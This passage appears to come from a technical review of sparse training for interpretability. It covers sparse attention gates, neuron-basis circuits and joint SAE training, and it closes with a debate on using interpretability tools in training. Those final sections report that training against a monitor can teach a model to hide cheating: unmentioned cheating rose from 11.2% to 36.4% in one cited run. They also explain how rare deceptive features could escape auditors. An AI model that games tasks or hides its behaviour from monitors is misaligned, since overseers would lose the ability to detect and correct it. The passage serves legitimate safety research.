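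To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in a sparse model and carried the change over to a dense model with four blocks. Changing the channel for quote type made the dense model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both examples by hand. The edits show that the bridges map to directions that influence the dense model, but the dense model's circuits could still differ from the sparse model's. The bridges also don't change the dense model's weights, so they don't make its activations easier to decompose.

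### Removing attention edges after pretraining

Attention has connections of another kind, from one token to another. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed most of these from finished models. Ordinary attention gives every token it can see a positive weight, however small, so they added a gate for each pair of tokens:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^T k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \left[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V .$$

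The query $q_i$ comes from the token that attends, and the key $k_j$ from the token it attends to. Each gate is either 0 or 1, and a smooth approximation lets gradients pass through the gates. The function $\sigma$ gives the probability that a gate is open, so the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of edges. The gates remain in the finished model.

Draye and colleagues didn't fix the strength of the penalty. They set a limit $\tau$ on the cross-entropy loss and removed as many edges as that allowed:

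$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \leq \tau .$$

In practice, training solves

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\,\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss instead of the regularizer. When the loss is above $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and training removes more edges.

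| Model | Original loss | Limit $\tau$ | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Final losses were within 0.01 nats of the limit. On 64-token texts, the average GPT-2 head kept fewer than ten attention edges, so most tokens in a typical head attended to no tokens.

The paper says the original pretraining loss was retained, but both loss limits allowed a small increase. Using a rough conversion from loss to compute based on Lomeli and colleagues' models, the increases are equivalent to training with about 10% less compute for GPT-2 and 29% less for OLMo.

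Draye and colleagues found circuits by ranking heads and edges by their effect on the answer and keeping the highest-ranked until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. Across four tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The result for heads is more informative because training had already removed more than 99% of all edges in the sparse models.

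They also fitted cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that predict the outputs of feed-forward layers, to both versions of GPT-2. Explaining 90% of the influence of one transcoder feature on another took 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse version. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

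This is close to a test with refitted dictionaries, but it measures the routes between features, not how well the dictionaries fit. Both sets of transcoders scored above 80% on a measure of how much of the computation they capture. Draye and colleagues don't compare them at equal sparsity, so the features themselves may be no easier to find in the sparse model.

They leave open whether a penalty from the start of training would produce simpler or qualitatively different circuits. In an encouraging toy experiment, they trained a small transformer to add two-digit numbers with a fixed penalty on edges, and it attended to the digits it had to add and to the carry only when there was one. Early sparsity pressure also made activations much sparser in Cetin and colleagues' experiments. With weights, however, Gao and colleagues got better results by starting with dense weights and slowly tightening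 the sparsity limit.

### How sparse are ordinary circuits?

A reduction in circuit size is measured against the size of ordinary circuits, which researchers may have overestimated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Earlier work had compared SAE features with the individual entries of a feed-forward layer's output, which are a weak baseline because the layer's last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

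A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two prompts, which gives noisy results. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the current input and needs only one backward pass. The resulting circuit was no larger than the SAE circuits. Its neurons, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 in the model, reproduced nearly all of the behavior, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

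The 16-fold result used neurons in its dense baseline, so this finding doesn't overturn it. But Gao and colleagues also counted connections to residual channels, which can make dense circuits look larger. Suppose one neuron influences another through the residual stream. In a dense model, the first can write to all 2,048 channels and the second can read from all of them, so the link can involve up to 4,096 weights. In a sparse model, the link can run through one shared channel, which takes only two weights. Arora and colleagues would count one edge in both cases. Some of the 16-fold difference therefore comes from how well features line up with channels. It is unknown how much would remain if researchers counted only neurons and the links between them.

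Sparse training may help most with those links. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reproduce more than 80% of the behavior. The strength of each edge also depends on the input, whereas a weight in a sparse model is the same for every input.

Neuron circuits could also be unfaithful. A researcher commenting on Drori's post suspected, but hadn't checked, that they share the weakness of pruned sparse circuits, because removing many nodes at once can have effects that happen to cancel out. This should be less likely when ranking neurons than when running a search that directly optimizes the result.

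Another strong baseline is to make an ordinary model's weights sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse matrices, chosen to give nearly the same outputs on a sample of activations $h$:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \leq K .$$

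Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. For comparison, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train a model with the same number of nonzero weights.

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
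|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

On two of four tasks, the fine-tuned factors and the sparse-pretrained model had circuits with similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the sparse-pretrained model's circuits barely lowered its score, perhaps because it had never learned those tasks well. At this level of sparsity, most of the benefit seems to be available without sparse pretraining. But the token counts make the reduction in training look larger than it is, because they leave out GPT-2's own pretraining. Both models also kept about 32% of their weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that keep one in 1,000.

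Sparse attention has not been compared with a baseline this strong. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to explain the original GPT-2's answer and 9 to explain the sparse version's. They ranked heads by testing them one at a time, but Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a mask gives much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution. If several heads in the original GPT-2 do the same job, a better search might explain its answer with far fewer than 61.

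## When the decomposition tool is part of the training objective

Penalties on weights or attention edges don't involve an SAE, so an SAE fitted afterwards is an independent check on them. Joint training gives up this independence because the model learns to lower the same kind of loss that researchers later use as evidence. An SAE's score is a proxy for how well a person can understand the model through the SAE, which is harder to measure. Once the model is trained to improve the score, the score can improve without the model becoming any easier to understand.

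Part of the problem is measurable. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss gap of 0.20 nats with a newly fitted SAE. A jointly trained model has a gap of 0.08 with its own SAE and 0.14 with a new one, at the same L0. Then

$$\underbrace{0.20-0.08}_{\text{apparent gain}} = \underbrace{(0.20-0.14)}_{\text{survives refitting}} + \underbrace{(0.14-0.08)}_{\text{specific to the joint SAE}} .$$

Half of the apparent gain occurs only with one pairing of model and SAE. This half comes from co-adaptation, in which the model and SAE adjust to each other and the score rises without a matching gain in understanding. The other half may also include some co-adaptation, since a model can change in ways that suit every SAE without becoming easier to understand.

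### Two features in one latent

Suppose two features, a formal tone and a legal subject, often occur together. Their directions are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when active. Out of 1,000 tokens, 90 have both features, 5 are only formal, 5 are only legal, and 900 have neither.

An SAE can use one latent for each feature, or a single latent that points halfway between them. On a token with both features, the merged latent gives the right direction. On a token with only one, its best reconstruction contains half of each feature, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. With an L1 coefficient of 0.2, the results are:

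| | Two latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to L0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Squared length reconstructed | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| SAE loss per token | 0.0361 | 0.0309 |

Merging nearly halves L0 and barely changes the reconstruction, so it lowers the total loss for any coefficient above about 0.09. It also frees a latent for another feature.

When the merged latent is strongly active, the text is both formal and legal. When it is about half as active, the text is only one of the two, and the latent doesn't indicate which. A description based on the strongest examples would be "formal legal writing". That is correct for 90% of the tokens that activate the latent, so an automated interpretability score might not reveal the problem.

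So far only the SAE has changed, and a better SAE could still separate the features. In joint training, the model can also change. On the ten tokens with only one feature, the reconstruction error pulls the activations towards the merged direction. If they move all the way, the model represents "formal only" and "legal only" identically, and the error of 0.5 disappears. With a weight of 1 on the reconstruction error, this lowers the total loss unless the distinction improves the prediction on those tokens by more than 0.5 nats. No SAE trained afterwards can separate the two cases, because their activations are the same.

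The first half of this process happens readily in SAEs trained on fixed activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents on a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE reached a squared error of 2.73 by mixing correlated features, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true feature directions and the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training won't settle on it from any starting point.

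This matters for the choice of L0 in joint training. Lai and Heimersheim aimed for about 10 active latents, but nobody knows how many features their model uses on a typical character. If the true number is higher, their SAEs probably mixed features throughout training and passed gradients from those mixtures to the model. In the toy experiments, an SAE didn't fully recover when its L0 started too low and later rose to the right value, but it learned the correct features when its L0 started too high and came down. A joint run might therefore be safer if it starts with a high L0.

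The result also weakens the main evidence for joint training. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0 can reject a correct dictionary in favor of one that mixes features. A better reconstruction-L0 curve for a regularized model could mean either that its features are easier to separate or that the model has already merged them.

Merged latents are also common without joint training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists them among the usual results of strong sparsity pressure, and cites earlier work in which a second SAE broke many latents down into sparse mixtures of more basic ones. Finding a few in a jointly trained model is therefore weak evidence that joint training caused them. It would be more useful to check whether they are more common there than in a matching model trained without the joint objective.

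*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains this kind of second SAE along with the first, and penalizes the first for latents that the second can break down. To check the result, the paper uses the phi coefficient to measure how often pairs of latents are active together beyond chance. Phi is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that are always active together. Mixed latents tend to overlap in when they activate, so a lower average suggests cleaner ones. But a complete merger would lower the average too. Separate latents for "formal" and "legal" have a phi of 0.94, and when one latent replaces both, that pair drops out of the average. The paper also uses automated interpretability scores, on the grounds that mixed latents tend to score poorly, but the mixture in the example above is easy to describe.

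### Information outside the reconstruction

A model can also keep a feature that the SAE doesn't represent. If training cuts the feature's strength from 1 to 0.1, the squared error from leaving it out falls from 1 to 0.01, and later layers can still use the feature if their weights for it grow tenfold. Dividing the loss by the length of the activations does little to prevent this, because one weak feature hardly affects the total length.

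The loss gap can detect this, because a model that depends on information in the reconstruction error makes worse predictions when the reconstruction replaces its activations. In Lai and Heimersheim's experiment, the gap shrank at a given L0, which is good evidence that their models did not move much important information into the error. The evidence is weaker for rare features, since each one has little effect on the average loss. A more sensitive check would be to train classifiers for rare features on the error itself, $x - \hat{x}$, in both models of a matched pair.

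Complexity can also move to a part of the model that has no penalty. Lai and Heimersheim put an SAE at every point between blocks, and the gap improved at all five points, so the improvement at one did not come at the expense of another. But their SAEs didn't cover the neurons and attention heads inside the blocks. A block could read a simple code from the residual stream, do something complicated with it, and write back another simple code. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know what information passes between blocks, but for someone tracing how the model computes its answer, the difficulty has only moved inside the blocks. The risk is greater if a developer uses only one SAE to save compute, because most of the model then has no penalty.

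### A code that one dictionary reads best

SAE training often finds a good dictionary but not the best one for its size and sparsity. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer, for example, new SAEs mostly failed to find the known directions. A model trained jointly with an SAE could therefore learn activations that this SAE fits well but a new SAE, trained on the finished model with the same settings, does not. If training always found the best SAE, this would be impossible, because the new SAE's training loss could never be higher than the joint one's.

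A joint SAE has an advantage in this search because it starts training while the model's features are still forming and can follow them as they move. The model's features also move towards directions the SAE already has. This may produce a dictionary that fits very well but that a new SAE, starting from random weights, is unlikely to find.

Such a dictionary might still describe the model's features better than any new one. But a good score can't establish that, because the same training produced both the score and the features. The same uncertainty applies to fine-tuning around a frozen SAE, and Chen and colleagues didn't resolve it because they never fitted a new SAE to an adapted model.

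### What Lai and Heimersheim saw

Lai and Heimersheim warned about merging but said they saw no sign of it. They based this on their experience of working with the features and didn't describe a systematic search, such as a count of latents with two meanings in regularized and ordinary models. Their model also predicted Shakespeare one character at a time, so there were few recognizable concepts whose merger a person would notice.

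In Lai's later debugger project, some latents seemed to change meaning with activation strength, as the merged latent for formal and legal text does. This similarity gives some reason for doubt, but the post on that project doesn't mention joint training, so those latents aren't evidence that joint training causes mergers.

In a comment on the original post, a reader asked why the researchers had discarded the SAEs from training, and suggested that an SAE trained with the model would seem more interpretable than it was. Lai replied that the original SAE was quite good and that he was using it in other experiments. He had fitted new ones to show that the model's weights had changed, because he wanted to present the method as a regularizer. The new SAEs also partly address the reader's concern. Nobody has published a comparison of the original and new SAEs on the same model, which would show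 how much of the gain depends on using the model with the SAE it was trained with.

### Tests and what they rule out

No single test covers every route.

| Test | What a good result rules out | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs with new seeds | A gain that only the joint SAE shows | Lai and Heimersheim |
| A different kind of dictionary | A gain that depends on one SAE design | Draye and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues fitted transcoders, but to models trained without an SAE |
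| Probes for known features | Loss or merging of those features | Chanin and colleagues (2024), on SAEs for ordinary models |
| Causal effects of latents | Latents that match a concept but don't affect the output as expected | Miller and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using the SAE from training |
| SAEs and probes in unpenalized layers | Complexity that has moved elsewhere | Apparently nobody, for joint training |

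A feature that is missing from one new SAE may still be in the model, so researchers should pool the latents of several new SAEs before deciding that joint training removed it. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) start from the finding that a single SAE captures only some of the features in a model's activations. They combined SAEs trained from different random initial weights, and the combination reconstructed activations better than one larger SAE with the same total number of latents.

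The new SAEs also need a suitable L0, or they will mix features themselves. In their toy models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the average overlap between dictionary directions was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 their method picked coincided with the best sparse probing results. Researchers could use this overlap to choose an L0 for each model in a pair, in addition to comparing the whole curves.

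Switching to a transcoder, or to an SAE with a different encoder, tests whether the model has adapted to one design. Like refitting with new seeds, this test can't detect a merger inside the model.

Probing can detect such a merger, but only if researchers choose the features in advance and test cases where only one of them is present. In the formal and legal example, a classifier that predicts "legal" whenever the merged latent is active is right on 99.5% of tokens, but on only half of the ten tokens that have just one of the features. If a probe trained directly on the activations does well on those ten tokens, the SAE merged the features. If the probe also fails on them but succeeds on the ordinary model, the model probably merged them.

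*A is for Absorption* combines probes with causal tests. The researchers trained probes on Gemma-2-2B to detect a token's first letter and compared them with the latents of existing SAEs. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it stayed off for the token "short". A latent for variants of "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. Deleting this second latent affected the model's choice of first letter far more than deleting any other, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the S component from it. The model therefore still held and used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that appeared to detect this feature missed the token.

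Chanin and colleagues found this problem, feature absorption, in every language model SAE they tested. An auditor who relied on the S latent would have missed "short", and a latent for deceptive behavior could have similar gaps. Joint training might make them more common, because the model and the SAE both benefit when one latent fires in place of two. Comparing first-letter latents in a regularized and an ordinary model would test this with little effort, although it requires models that predict whole words, unlike the Shakespeare one.

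Causal tests that use the joint SAE also have a weakness. The later layers in Miller and colleagues' model had trained on the SAE's reconstructions, so their successful edits show only that the dictionary can effectively control the adapted model. Showing that the latents are separate features requires edits that leave related features unchanged. Turning up the merged latent to make a text more formal, for example, would fail this test because it would also make the text read more like legal writing.

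### Should interpretability tools be used in training at all?

Some AI safety writers object to any training that uses interpretability tools, because they want to keep those tools for checking the finished model. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that people need the tool to detect misbehavior, and that a model trained against it may learn to defeat it instead of behaving better.

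There is a similar result for language models' written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which pressure on the reasoning cut terms related to cheating by 61%, while the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Byrnes agrees with the objection for ordinary language model training, but he makes an exception for systems that keep their beliefs separate from their desires. If a tool reads only the beliefs and its output trains only the desires, no gradient directly trains the beliefs to mislead the tool. He thinks the human brain works roughly like this, and he cautions that the tool can still fail in less direct ways. Joint SAE training falls well outside his exception because its gradient flows directly into the activations that the SAE reads.

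But the gradient has a different aim. A detector learns to tell bad behavior from good, and a model that keeps misbehaving can lower its penalty by making the detector wrong. The two then work against each other. In joint training, the model and the SAE lower the same loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\phi}\;\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}(\theta,\phi)\big],$$

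where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the SAE's. No term in this loss labels a behavior as bad, so the model gains nothing by hiding one in particular. A commenter on Byrnes's post drew the same distinction, arguing that the forbidden technique becomes acceptable if the feedback loop rewards interpretability. The commenter's example was a system that learns by rewriting its own prompt in plain English, which people can then read.

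This addresses the worry about deliberate concealment better than the worry about losing a reliable tool. The SAE loss puts rare features at a disadvantage, whatever they represent. If a model seldom behaves deceptively, the features behind that behavior may be among the first to merge with others or end up in the reconstruction error. An auditor would then miss them even if training had never rewarded the model for hiding them.

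Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the field knows too little to rule anything out (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, 2026). He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason why a model's internals should be off limits when its outputs are not. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check that the objectors want to protect; for example, he doesn't trust any current lie detector.

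Nanda worries more about retraining a probe throughout training than about keeping it frozen. If the probe stays frozen, researchers can probably train another one afterwards. If they keep retraining it, the model may eventually lose any representation that such a probe can read. But he is describing a model and a probe that work against each other. In joint training, the SAE also updates at every step, but it and the model lower the same loss. These updates should keep the activations readable for SAEs, though what the SAEs read may be merged features. If the SAE is frozen instead, the model may adapt to the quirks of one fixed dictionary.

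A commenter on Nanda's post objected that if a method improves a product, companies will assume that it doesn't damage their tools until somebody shows that it does. This is a serious concern for methods such as those that stop a model from cheating on its tasks. It applies less to SAE regularization, which takes much more compute and has no known benefit for large models' performance.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to shape what models learn. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its co-founder Thomas McGrath proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs and transcoders. Testing happens once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He reports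 that Goodfire used a probe to reward a model for avoiding hallucinations, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The probe read a frozen copy of the model during training. McGrath offers this as early evidence that training with a tool need not ruin it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and McGrath says that all the solutions are still hypothetical and need extensive testing.

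He also notes that the proposal is limited because the most successful interpretability tools rely on a shared assumption about how models represent information. A change that makes one inaccurate may therefore do the same to the others. For a model trained with SAEs, a new SAE or a transcoder is thus a weak held-out tool. A linear probe is somewhat more independent because it tests for a concept that a person chose, but it also assumes that the concept has a direction. Activation oracles rely on fewer such assumptions, but nobody has yet tried one on a model trained with an SAE loss.

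Researchers also must not use a held-out tool to make decisions about training. If they train ten models with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that scores best on the held-out tool, that tool has helped select the weights, and they need a different tool for the final check.
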